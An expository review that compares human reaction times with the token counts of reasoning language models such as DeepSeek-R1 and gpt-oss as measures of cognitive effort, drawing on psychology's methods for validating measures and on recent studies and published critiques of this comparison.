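# Token counts and compute as measures of cognitive effort in language models

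## What reaction time measures in people and what can be counted in a model

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text, reading and writing in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Since 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write out intermediate working before they answer, and this working can run from a few dozen tokens to many thousands, depending on the question. Some researchers treat the number of tokens as a measure of the model's effort. The idea comes from psychology, where experimenters have spent a century and a half inferring people's mental processes partly from how long they take to respond.

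Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, gave 1,854 people and six language models the same pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair more likely broke a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, so that the slur could not settle the choice, people took about 31% longer to decide, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more tokens. Earlier research had found that token counts predict human response times on arithmetic and logic problems, so the pattern is probably not limited to this task. Longer response times and higher token counts do not by themselves show that the models, or even the people, worked harder.

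### Inferring mental processes from time

Reaction time is the time from the presentation of a problem to a person's response. In the 1860s, Franciscus Donders, a Dutch ophthalmologist and physiologist, developed the first systematic method for drawing conclusions from it. In one of his tasks, several signals could appear, but the person responded to only one of them. In another, each signal had its own response. The second task requires everything the first does, plus the selection of a response, so Donders subtracted the first time from the second to find how long the selection takes, which nobody can observe directly. In a hypothetical example, if people need 240 milliseconds for the first task and 290 for the second, selecting a response takes 50 milliseconds.

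The extra 50 milliseconds measure the time taken to choose only if adding the choice doesn't change the other steps. A person who expects to choose may also look at the signal more carefully or have the finger less ready to move, and the 50 milliseconds would then include the time added by those changes.

A century later, the American psychologist Saul Sternberg avoided that assumption with his additive-factors method, which keeps all the steps and changes how long they take. A person memorizes a few digits, sees one more digit and reports whether it belonged to the set. A bigger set slows the answer, by about 38 milliseconds per digit in Sternberg's original experiments. Blurring the digit on the screen also slows it. Suppose that blur affects only the step of recognizing the digit, that set size affects only the step of searching memory, and that one step finishes before the other starts.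 The delays should then add up, so if blur adds 70 milliseconds with one digit in memory, it should also add 70 with six. If blur slows the answer more when the set is larger, the two factors must act on some step in common. Delays that add up are weaker evidence that the factors act on separate steps, because models in which the steps overlap in time can also produce delays that nearly add.

Donders's and Sternberg's methods both compare reaction times between conditions that an experimenter has built, with a theory of what changed between them. A raw time of 900 milliseconds means very little on its own. Both methods estimate how long a process lasts, and neither Donders nor Sternberg was trying to measure how much effort people made.

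### Why the clock is an imperfect guide even to people

Davidson notes that a reaction time includes the time spent on perception, reading, attention, deliberation and moving the hand. A sixty-word problem takes longer to read than a twenty-word one, before any reasoning starts. Experimenters have tried to separate these parts with better equipment. The psychologist Arthur Jensen built a box on which people held down a home button, released it when a light came on and then pressed the button under that light. The release was meant to mark the end of the decision, but people could let go early and finish deciding while moving their hand to the other button.

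Caution also adds time. A person who badly wants to avoid mistakes will check an answer that someone else would give at once to the same problem. In online surveys, some people rush through the questions, while others get distracted, and the recorded time includes the time they spend thinking about something else.

A quick answer can come from an easy problem or from one that the person has abandoned. People usually work harder as a task gets harder, but according to *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018), this relationship no longer holds when the incentives are too low or the demands too high. Averaging over many people removes the effect of random lapses, but not of factors that vary systematically with the problem, such as its length on the page or the fact that most people give up on it.

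### Three things called effort

The everyday word "effort" runs together three properties that can come apart.

Difficulty is a property of the task. Inzlicht and colleagues tie it especially to how error-prone a task is, and give the example of holding seven items in memory rather than three. The amount of processing is how many steps and comparisons someone carries out when attempting the task, and for how long. Cognitive effort in the strict sense is a commitment of mental resources that involves some sacrifice and that the person can increase or withhold. Someone who can do algebra may still fail a simple algebra problem for lack of effort. A task can also be difficult without calling for effort. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) gives the example of perceiving a degraded image, where people make many errors although straining does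 not feel like part of the task.

The most important distinction for language models is between processing and commitment, which psychologists also draw in their own field. *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* (2026) separates "exogenous" effort, the resources that a task recruits automatically as it gets harder, from "endogenous" effort, a person's voluntary control over how far to engage. Exogenous effort could rise with difficulty even in a system that has no such control.

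The main reason to think mental effort is a burden is that people avoid it. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) let 43 people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. Each card showed a digit, and its color told the person whether to judge the digit's size or whether it was even. The task changed on 10% of cards in the easier deck and 90% in the other, but nobody told the participants this. On average, they drew from the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 favored it. They believed the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they were not trying to leave early. Fourteen people made more errors on the easier deck, and they still chose it 80% of the time.

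People might dislike slow trials rather than demanding ones, so a further experiment separated time from demand. Participants filled or cleared a board of 88 squares, four squares per key press, and won the round by reaching either a full or an empty board. Partway through many rounds, the number of filled squares changed abruptly, so someone who had been filling the board might now face an almost empty one. The fastest way to win was then to switch to clearing, but that meant reversing the rule that linked colors to keys. People chose the slower strategy in 43% of such cases, compared with 34% at the start of a round, when they had no old rule to abandon. This suggests that they accepted a later finish to avoid a mental switch. Kool and colleagues acknowledge that habit could explain some of this behavior, because people tend to repeat a rule they are already using. Still, if the interpretation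 holds even in part, people can take more time while making less effort, so time cannot serve as a measure of effort.

Other experiments measure mental effort by what people will give up or endure to avoid it. In a memory task called the N-back, people watch a stream of letters and report whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Otto and colleagues review findings that people rate the task as more effortful as N rises, and that they forgo money to avoid the hardest levels, with some choosing physical pain instead.

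The source of mental effort's cost is unsettled. Shenhav and colleagues, in *Toward a Rational and Mechanistic Account of Mental Effort* (2017), report that most researchers regard mental effort as aversive and trace it to people's limited capacity for cognitive control, the ability to override habit in favor of a goal. They consider it unclear why that capacity is limited or why using it should be unpleasant. One proposal is that effort has an opportunity cost: attention spent on the N-back is not available for anything else, including daydreaming. Kool and Botvinick, in *Mental labour* (2018), likewise call effort familiar from introspection but scientifically elusive, and single out the question of when people choose to invest it. Not everyone accepts this economic account. *When do we experience effort?* (2026) rejects the view that the feeling of effort is a signal of costs, and Inzlicht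 and colleagues collect cases in which people seek effort out, as mountaineers do.

The main distinction holds despite this disagreement. To show that a person has committed effort, a psychologist looks for something the person could have held back and had some reason to. With a language model, the obvious costs of extra computation fall on whoever pays for the electricity. Something inside the model may still act as a reason to limit computation, but a count of processing is not evidence of it.

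### How a model writes, and what there is to count

A language model produces text one token at a time. The text so far goes through the network once, from input to output, in a forward pass, which gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software uses these probabilities to pick a token, usually with some randomness, and appends it to the text. The process repeats on the longer text until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the answer or the text reaches the operator's limit.

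Intermediate text can help because each token becomes part of the input for all later ones. A model multiplying two large numbers can write down a partial product and use it later. Without the written step, it has to do the whole calculation in the forward passes that produce the answer.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write such text before answering. This intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, or "chain of thought" in many papers. Developers typically combine two kinds of training, as Davidson describes. In one, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In the other, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely.

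Researchers who want a model's counterpart to reaction time have several candidates.

Researchers usually measure the length of a model's reasoning trace in tokens. This count is easy to obtain because companies that sell access to reasoning models generally report it even when they keep the trace private. Davidson, for example, could count tokens for OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, but relied on summaries that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied to analyze what the reasoning contained. Comparisons are safest within one model because two models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

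Total computation is the number of arithmetic operations a model performs. For a standard design, a common approximation is two operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network). A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 20 billion operations per token, or 20 trillion for a trace of 1,000 tokens. A model ten times larger reaches the same total after 100 tokens, so a larger model can produce fewer tokens than a smaller one and still use more computation. Within one model, token count and computation rise together because each forward pass takes nearly the same number of operations whatever the question.

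Latency is the wall-clock time between sending a request and receiving the answer. It is the closest match to reaction time in form, but it depends on the hardware and how many other people are using it.

The effort setting lets a user tell a reasoning model how much to reason, often by choosing low, medium or high. It is an instruction, not a measure of effort, so researchers have to establish separately what it changes.

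### Construct validity

If trace length and human reaction time rise and fall together, the next question is what we can infer from that correlation. Psychologists faced this question long ago with personality and intelligence tests, and the standard answer goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety or intelligence, that people do not observe directly but assume to show up in test scores. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure reflects the construct its users say it measures. It matters whenever no single observable quantity can define the construct.

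One of their examples is hunger, which an experimenter can define as the hours since an animal last ate. But a theorist who uses "hunger" to mean what the animal's tissues need will not accept that definition, because it leaves out how much energy the animal has burned since eating. Time spent on a problem is a similarly incomplete measure of mental effort.

Cronbach and Meehl also show how to support an interpretation. In their example, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Using the test to predict sweating requires only a description of the conditions, but claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might instead measure academic ambition. Ambition becomes unlikely when the test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the person is and .68 with an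 established anxiety scale, while its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible. The claim is supported by a web of relations, which they call a nomological network, linking the construct to other constructs and, at enough points, to things that anyone can observe.

By that standard, "trace length predicts reaction time" resembles the sweating result, and "trace length measures cognitive effort" resembles the claim about anxiety. Reaction time can still help validate trace length, even though it is a rough measure itself. People first accepted thermometers because mercury expanded when things felt hot, although touch is far less accurate than a thermometer. Thermometers then gave regular results, such as stable melting points, and physics eventually explained why they worked. Trace length would need similar evidence, beyond its agreement with reaction time, to be established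 as a measure of cognitive effort.

Coaching can help show whether a test measures ability. When coaching raises a pupil's test score, the score still reflects ability if their schoolwork also improves; otherwise, the test is a poor measure of ability. Developers can train a model to produce longer or shorter traces far more thoroughly than any tutor can coach a pupil.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a procedure for testing two kinds of validity. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other, independent measures of the same property, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too well with measures of different properties. Researchers check for convergence much more often than for discrimination, which can leave them unsure what they have measured. In one study that Campbell and Fiske discuss,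 hunger and thirst in animals were both measured by how much the animals ran in an activity wheel. The two scores correlated at .87, about as high as each score's correlation with itself on retesting (.83 and .92). Hunger measured in the wheel correlated at only .48 with hunger measured in a different apparatus, an obstruction box. Evidently, much of what the wheel measured was the animals' readiness to run in wheels.

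On this view, every measurement combines a trait with a method, and the method itself affects the scores. A token count measures written text, so anything that makes the text longer raises the count, including a wordy style or a solution that takes many lines to write out. If trace length measures effort, it should agree with other signs of effort and depend little on style or the space a solution takes up. Davidson partly addressed this by keeping all the inputs close to the same length, which makes it harder to attribute longer traces to longer questions.

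### The ceiling on a correlation

Before anyone can call a correlation high or low, there is a limit to consider. Reliability is the consistency with which a measure puts things in the same order when the measurement is repeated. Noise in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them, and classical test theory gives the amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

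Since a true correlation cannot exceed 1, two measures cannot be expected to correlate above the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) took a personality scale with a reliability of .8 and a brain-imaging measure with a reliability of .7. Even if the underlying relationship were perfect, the expected correlation would be just under .75. Yet many published correlations between brain activity and personality were higher. When the team asked the researchers how they had calculated them, more than half acknowledged averaging only the spots in the brain image whose correlations had already passed a chosen threshold.

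Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of what the correlation would have been without noise. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced this correction, but it is unreliable in small or noisy samples. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

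"Reliable" can mean that an effect replicates or that a measure ranks people consistently. The Stroop effect, in which people name the ink color of a word more slowly when the word spells a different color, is reliable in the first sense, since it appeared in every attempt of a large replication project. But Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain in *The reliability paradox* that an effect which nearly everyone shows to a similar degree is poorly suited to ranking people, because they differ too little. The same applies when researchers rank problems instead of people. Reaction times and trace lengths will both order problems consistently if the set runs from trivial to very hard. If the problems are nearly equal in difficulty, noise largely determines the order, and a weak correlation between the two measures may only reflect how little the problems differ. Both measures are noisy, and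 trace lengths vary even between a model's repeated attempts at one question because its tokens are chosen randomly.

Averaging raises reliability, sometimes greatly. In Davidson's experiment, a person's time on an individual decision and the length of a model's trace correlated at only .15 to .19. Davidson then sorted the pairs of posts by the kinds of slur they contained, which gave 28 combinations with an average of nearly a thousand decisions each. The averages for these combinations correlated at .85 to .93. This shows that the kinds of comparison that slow people down also lengthen the traces, but a long trace on one pair of posts doesn't guarantee that a particular person would find that pair hard.

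## Seven reasoning tasks given to people and to DeepSeek-R1

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, PNAS, November 2025) compared people and models on seven kinds of problem, from simple sums to puzzles with colored grids, whereas Davidson used a single kind of judgment. It is the strongest evidence so far that trace lengths follow human reaction times, and several later papers reuse its data or dispute its conclusions.

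The main model in the study was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek built it from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as math. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes R1 as spending fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, with some overthinking of simple questions. R1 could therefore be expected to write more on problems that are harder for it, but it was an open question whether the same problems are hard for people.

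### The tasks and the measures

Two later papers give the size of each task. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reran six of the seven tasks on other models, and *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (by a different Wang, 2026) reanalyzed the public data from three of the seven.

| Task | What the person does | Problems | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | Solves a problem written in numerals | 84 | 60 people and 1,680 answers across both formats |
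| Arithmetic in words | Solves a problem written in words | 84 | (included above) |
| Syllogisms | Judges what follows from statements such as "all A are B" | 32 | 24 people |
| Logical consistency | Judges whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 people |
| Relational reasoning | Links comparisons, as in "A is taller than B, B is taller than C" | 84 to 86 | 310 people, 20,052 answers |
| Intuitive reasoning | Judges causes in short stories | 144 | 58 people, 1,536 answers |
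| ARC | Infers a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

On average, about ten people answered each problem in arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and ARC, but more than 230 answered each problem in relational reasoning.

The study measured people's reaction time on each problem, averaged over everyone who saw it, and the number of tokens in R1's reasoning trace. De Varda told MIT News, in *The cost of thinking* (2025), that clock time made no sense for the model because it depends more on the hardware than on the problem. R1 attempted each problem once, picking the most probable token at every step instead of choosing at random.

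The researchers took the logarithm of both measures before comparing them. Reaction times and token counts both have a long tail of very large values, and a few of these could dominate a correlation between the raw numbers. On a logarithmic scale, going from 100 tokens to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The comparison therefore tests whether the model's token count grows by a constant factor each time people's reaction time doubles.

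The cost correlation is the correlation between human reaction times and the model's trace lengths on the same problems. De Varda and colleagues calculated it in two ways. Within a task, each point is one problem, so the correlation shows whether, for example, the sums that take people longer also produce longer traces. Across tasks, each point is the average for a whole task, so the correlation shows whether, for example, syllogisms take people longer than sums and also produce longer traces.

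### Problems of the same kind

Within tasks, the correlation between the human and model measures of effort averaged 0.57, which means the two measures share about a third of their variation (0.57 squared).

Noise in people's response times limits how high the correlation of 0.57 could have been. To estimate the noise, researchers randomly divide the participants into two groups, average the times for each problem within each group and correlate the two sets of averages. The resulting correlation, called split-half reliability, ranged from 0.60 to 0.93 depending on the task. Even a perfectly consistent model that matched people's true times could be expected to reach only about 0.77 on the noisiest task and 0.96 on the least noisy. The correlation of 0.57 is substantial, but it leaves much of the consistent variation in human times unexplained.

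The average also hides large differences between tasks. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, cites correlations of 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning from the original article. Hundreds of people answered each relational problem, so noise in the human times probably doesn't explain the low second figure. On ARC, Wang found rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models, including R1. Hu and Wang left out ARC and found correlations from 0.24 to 0.91 for two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

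A researcher with only R1's traces could guess fairly well which problems in some sets would slow people down, but would often be wrong about which of two ARC puzzles takes people longer.

### Prompt length and the model without reasoning training

Longer problems take people longer to read, and they may also give a model more to restate and work through. De Varda and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation to control for prompt length. They predicted reaction time and trace length separately from the length of each problem's text, then correlated the two sets of prediction errors. This reduced the correlation between reaction time and trace length to 0.43.

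Some of the original match therefore came from length. But controlling for length probably also removes some real difficulty. A sum with three numbers is longer on the page than a sum with two, and it also requires another addition. The control removes part of the effect of that extra addition, so 0.43 may understate how closely the two measures match on the reasoning itself.

DeepSeek did not train DeepSeek-V3 to write a separate reasoning trace, so V3's token count covers its whole output. That count had a correlation of 0.44 with the time people took, compared with 0.57 for R1. The shared variation was therefore about 19% for V3 and 32% for R1. Even without the reasoning training, V3's token counts shared more than half as much variation with human times as R1's did.

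A mundane explanation for V3's result is that any model that writes out its working will write more when a problem has more steps, and people also take longer over such problems. Training a model to reason seems to strengthen this relation but is not its only source. The main exception is ARC, where Wang reports a correlation of -0.05 for V3 and positive correlations for all five reasoning models. However, V3 solved only 4.5% of the ARC puzzles, so its output there comes mostly from failed attempts, and the comparison is weak evidence of how a competent model without reasoning training would behave.

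The finding also held when De Varda and colleagues repeated the analysis on five other reasoning models: two Qwen models from Alibaba, a GLM model from Z.ai and the two gpt-oss models. These models come from several companies but share a general design and style of training, so their results are less independent than results from five unrelated kinds of machine would be.

### A correlation over seven averages

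Across the seven tasks, human effort and R1's effort had a correlation of 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort for both, and ARC took the most.

Noise is a much smaller problem for the correlation across tasks than for those within tasks. Each point averages all the problems in a task and all the people who answered them, so the highest correlation that noise allows is close to 1, and 0.97 is not suspiciously high. Chance is also a poor explanation, because few of the 5,040 ways of pairing the seven human averages with the seven model averages would give such a close match.

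The size of the correlation is still uncertain because there are only seven data points. The standard formula would give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.80 to just under 1 if the tasks were a random sample of all reasoning tasks, but researchers chose them, partly according to which human data existed. Two of the seven are the same arithmetic in different notation, so there are arguably only six kinds of problem.

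Two extreme tasks, one needing very little effort and one needing a lot, can also produce a high correlation even when the other five show none. Suppose people's average effort on seven tasks, on some logarithmic scale, is 0, 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 and 10, and a model's effort on the same tasks is 0, 6, 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 10. The correlation is zero over the five middle tasks but 0.95 over all seven.

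The real data are somewhat more convincing than this example. Hu and Wang dropped ARC because other researchers regard it as more a test of vision than of verbal reasoning, and still found a cross-task correlation of about 0.89 with the gpt-oss models. The match is therefore not due solely to ARC, the most demanding task. It is hard to conclude much more from six tasks, two of them arithmetic.

The tasks also differ in how much reading and writing they require. People answer an ARC puzzle by editing the cells of a grid, which takes time even after they have found the rule, and a model that works through the puzzle in text also has to write out rows of cells. For a sum, both write only a few digits. Part of the gap between arithmetic and ARC may therefore come from reading the problem and writing the answer, not from thinking. The within-task control for prompt length doesn't settle this,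 because it compares problems that share a format.

The figure of 0.97 supports the modest claim that, on these tasks, R1's average token use ranks kinds of problem in nearly the same order as human time does, with similar proportional gaps. It is not evidence that people find one sum harder than another when R1's trace for it is longer. The within-task correlation is the relevant figure for that comparison, and it is much lower.

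### Choosing the best explanation for a story

Arthur set out to avoid another weakness of the original tasks, which is that a syllogism's form partly reveals its difficulty. It is easy to see that if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, but harder to see that if some A are not B and all C are B, then some A are not C. A model that had learned which forms are hard could write more in response to them without searching any harder for the answer.

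Arthur used abductive reasoning, which means picking the best explanation when the evidence doesn't settle the question. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to make something seem like part of the act. The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that Alec's phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but nothing in the grammar points to it or shows how hard the choice will be.

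The experiment had 160 such problems and 120 participants, and about 30 people answered each problem. Problem length alone accounted for 45% of the variation in reaction time (a correlation of 0.669). People spent much of their time reading. Without a control for length, any model that wrote more about longer stories would have seemed to match human reaction times.

With length removed, all seven reasoning models still had positive cost correlations, ranging from 0.229 for the smaller of two Qwen models to 0.552 for gpt-oss-120b. R1's was 0.327. Model size did not predict the correlation. gpt-oss-20b reached 0.41, higher than R1 and Kimi K2, which each have more than thirty times as many parameters. Accuracy did not predict it either. gpt-oss-120b had the highest correlation but the lowest accuracy, at 82.5%, while R1 was the most accurate, at 89.4%, although differences that small could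 be due to chance on 160 problems.

Arthur estimates that the best model explains 35% of the variation in human times that is not due to noise. The same calculation for R1 gives about 12%, which is a real but weak relation. Once story length is set aside, R1's token count does not reflect most of what makes one story slower than another for people.

When prompted to think step by step, V3 had a correlation of 0.197, the lowest of the eight models, but its difference from R1 was not statistically significant. Arthur suggests that V3 can handle everyday stories without long reasoning because they are so common in training text, and expects a wider gap on harder problems such as detective stories. That may be right, but it is unclear from these data whether reasoning training made R1's token counts match human effort more closely.

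One part of the experiment suggests that the original correlations were too low. A model's single attempt at a problem is a noisy measurement, as is one person's time on it. Arthur ran three models repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and averaged the trace lengths for each problem. For gpt-oss-20b, averaging 25 attempts raised the correlation from 0.41 to about 0.55. The correlation for the smaller Qwen model rose from 0.23 to 0.32, and R1's small rise was not significant. However, the averaged attempts also differed from the single ones in having randomness. Arthur thinks averaging accounts for most of the increase because it reduces noise. This is plausible, but confirming it would require a comparison with single random attempts. If it is correct, the correlation of 0.57 reported by de Varda and colleagues is probably an underestimate, because it rests on one attempt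 per problem.

Models and people also tended to fail on the same stories. Human accuracy was 82.5% on the problems R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning and had not memorized the publicly available answers. Another possibility is that some official explanations in the dataset are not the best ones, particularly those that both a strong model and about half the people rejected.

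### Words that do not exist

A test on invented words gave a much less favorable result. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) used two Italian experiments in which people matched words by intuition. In the first, participants saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, seemed closer to it in meaning. In the second, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Each experiment had 50 items and 60 participants.

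When the researchers split the participants into random halves, the two halves agreed closely on which choice they favored for each item, with reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.90. Their choices evidently depended on something in the sound or spelling of the words.

Chen and colleagues recorded reasoning tokens from R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini in two experiments, each with two versions of the instructions. Of the eight resulting cost correlations, only one was statistically significant, at 0.28, for o4-mini in the first experiment with the plain instructions. R1's four values were -0.10, 0.21, 0.02 and -0.05. The 0.28 is weak evidence, because if the eight tests were independent, the probability of getting at least one significant result by chance would be about one in three.

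The researchers also measured human difficulty by how evenly people split between the two options. In the second experiment, o4-mini wrote more tokens on items that split people more evenly, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.29 under the two instructions. R1 showed no such relation in either experiment. Whether token counts track human difficulty on this material depends on the model and on how difficulty is measured.

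A test with only fifty items would miss a true correlation as large as R1's on the abductive stories about a third of the time. Still, R1's four correlations average 0.02, which would be surprising if its token use were generally linked to human thinking time.

The models' inconsistent answers may help explain why the match disappeared. R1 gave the same answer in all three runs on only 32% to 52% of the items, depending on the experiment and instructions. For o4-mini, the range was 16% to 32%. Coin flips would agree on 25%. Models read these words as fragments that often don't correspond to the parts Italian speakers notice, and they seem to have had little basis for choosing an answer. They could still produce reasoning text, but its length didn't depend on any stable property of the item.

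A sum has steps that a person and a model can both carry out, and it takes longer when there are more of them. Judging that *mavinchi* sounds more like alcoholism than *enfi* does may involve no such steps. The correlation between trace length and human response time appears to depend on problems whose structure dictates much of the work, which would also explain why it is often high where the steps are easy to count. If trace length measured mental effort in general, the correlation should have held up better when the material changed.

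### A bird and a car

In early 2026, PNAS published a letter by Marin Dujmović titled *No deep insights into the alignment between human and deep learning reasoning processes*. According to Hu and Wang, Dujmović compares a bird to a car to argue that two systems can have correlated behavior without sharing a mechanism.

People and R1 may both take longer over problems with more steps while carrying out those steps quite differently. Similarly, someone who timed a pigeon and a car over the same seven routes would probably find a correlation close to 0.97, because both take longer to go farther. The result would be reliable and would hold for other birds and cars, but it wouldn't help anyone learn about wings by studying engines, or the reverse.

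De Varda and colleagues replied that the match in effort between people and the model is "an empirical phenomenon worth explaining". As Hu and Wang describe the reply, the team defends the match at the rational level, not the algorithmic one. An algorithmic account describes the steps a system goes through. A rational account describes what a system should do given its goal and limited resources, whatever steps it uses. Two systems that are both good at allocating limited processing to the problems that need it should use more on the same problems, even if one is a brain and the other is an artificial neural network.

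Dujmović is right about mechanism, and the authors barely disagree. They told MIT News that they still want to know whether the models represent information as the brain does and how those representations turn into solutions. De Varda added that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is correct, and that the real computation probably doesn't take place in language. Correlated totals cannot settle these questions. That would also take tests like Sternberg's, in which researchers change particular features of a problem and check whether their effects combine in the same way in people and models.

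But the letter's title goes too far if taken literally. The match between people's response times and the model's token counts could have failed, and it largely did for the invented words. These measures alone can't explain how people or the model reason, but comparing where they match and where they don't can show which features of a task matter to each.

The data also don't establish the reply's claim that the system uses its resources rationally, meaning that it spends more where spending more is worth it. Testing that claim requires knowing how much the extra tokens improve the answer and whether the improvement justifies the extra compute, and the correlation measures neither. A system that wrote one line for every step would produce the same correlation without weighing anything. R1's developers acknowledge that it tends to overthink simple questions, which is weak evidence against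 strictly rational use. It is safer to say that people and reasoning models respond to some of the same demands in the problems.

In another letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) dispute that the correlations are causal. Yueqing Hu, in a separate letter, doubts that the traces faithfully represent the computation behind them.

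Vankov and colleagues also note that the original article draws a larger conclusion from its findings, which is that they challenge the view that humanlike thinking requires a symbolic architecture, meaning a system built to manipulate explicit symbols by rules. This conclusion doesn't require people and R1 to share a mechanism, so the comparison between the bird and the car doesn't rule it out. A car shows that wings are not necessary for covering distance, and a neural network with humanlike patterns of effort would show that a symbolic architecture is not necessary for producing them. A defender of symbolic architectures could reply that R1 writes its intermediate steps down as symbols and reads them back, and that this may be why its patterns of effort are humanlike.

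## Changing the effort setting of gpt-oss

If a long reasoning trace contains work that a hard problem requires, a model that writes less should make more mistakes. A correlation between trace length and human reaction times can't show this, so Vankov and colleagues varied how much gpt-oss wrote on the same problems and checked whether its accuracy changed.

They cite earlier cases in which an intervention undercut a promising correlation. Centaur's developers presented the language model as a guide to theories of human cognition, but it can repeat 256 digits without a mistake, whereas most people manage about seven. Brain-Score rates neural networks by how closely they resemble the brain's mechanisms for recognizing objects. Researchers manipulated the images and found that its predictions depended largely on the backgrounds.

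### Removing the trace

The experiment used gpt-oss-120b on six of the seven original tasks. OpenAI trained the model to write traces of different lengths at low, medium and high effort, and Vankov and colleagues added a condition with no trace. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the six tasks.

They also looked at 12 addition problems with single-digit or double-digit numbers. People took longer over the double-digit sums, but the model wrote about as many tokens for both kinds. They argue that it should have written many more tokens for the larger numbers if its reasoning resembled people's.

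Their explanation is that developers train reasoning models on data with longer demonstrations for harder problems. A model could learn that certain problems usually have long solutions and write a long text for them, whether or not it needs the extra computation. Its token counts would then correlate with how long people take only because people find the same problems hard.

This is plausible, but the letter does not test it, and OpenAI has not published the training data for gpt-oss. The explanation also fits R1 less well, because DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, not on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning could still produce a habit of writing at length, but only if long attempts on hard problems tended to earn more reward.

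De Varda and colleagues replied in a letter titled *Reasoning traces are linked to accuracy and capture key dimensions of problem complexity* (2026). A link between traces and accuracy answers the objection only if it holds when an experimenter changes the trace. On complexity, the letter compares easier and harder sums in four ways, which Hu and Wang later adopted for their own experiment. According to Hu and Wang, De Varda and colleagues attribute long traces for sums like 2 + 2 to a floor effect, meaning that token counts grow with complexity but reach a minimum on trivial problems.

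A floor on token counts could hide a real effect of difficulty. Suppose that restating the question and presenting the answer takes 27 tokens whatever the sum, and that the calculation takes three tokens for single digits and six for double digits. The total rises only 10%, from 30 to 33, although the calculation has doubled in length. A small rise in the total is therefore compatible with a link between tokens and difficulty, but most of a short trace would then measure something other than calculation.

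### Accuracy with no room to rise

Vankov and colleagues expected longer traces to raise accuracy and shorter ones to lower it. When the model already gets nearly everything right on a task, longer traces can't raise accuracy much, though shorter ones could still lower it. Similarly, a person adding 7 and 5 will do no better with thirty seconds than with three, but this doesn't show that thinking time is irrelevant to arithmetic.

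Several of the tasks are this easy for current models. Wang left arithmetic out of the reanalysis because every reasoning model scored at ceiling on it. On relational reasoning, each model made only five to eight errors, and Wang could compare models with people on 58 problems. If longer reasoning corrected four of eight errors and introduced no new ones, the improvement would still not be statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.125). The logical consistency task has only 20 problems, so a single answer changes accuracy by five percentage points.

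Arthur found that higher effort helped on the harder problems, where there was more room for improvement. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, answered the 160 abductive stories at low and at high effort, and its overall accuracy rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%. On the 52 stories that people found hardest, it rose from 53.8% to 69.2% (from 28 correct answers to 36). On the other 108 stories, the model gave two fewer correct answers at high effort. A gain like this would barely show in an average over a set of easy problems.

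*The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* found a larger effect, using a chain of prompts to make models keep reflecting until they had written a minimum number of tokens. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, answered 58.1% of questions correctly with a minimum of 128 tokens and 80.1% with 1,024. The general-purpose Gemma-3 27B improved only from 62.1% to 66.8%. The prompts changed what the models did as well as how much they wrote, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. It does show that extended reasoning can improve accuracy a great deal when a model starts well below the accuracy it can reach.

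Higher effort doesn't always help on harder problems. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) covers questions that require a model to work out what people believe or intend. Higher effort made no significant difference on two of the simpler question sets, and long reasoning hurt performance on more complex ones.

The ceiling objection therefore weakens half of the case made by Vankov and colleagues. Longer traces could hardly have improved accuracy on tasks the model had already mastered, so finding no gain there tells us little. But accuracy could still have fallen a long way when they removed the trace, and in most tasks it didn't.

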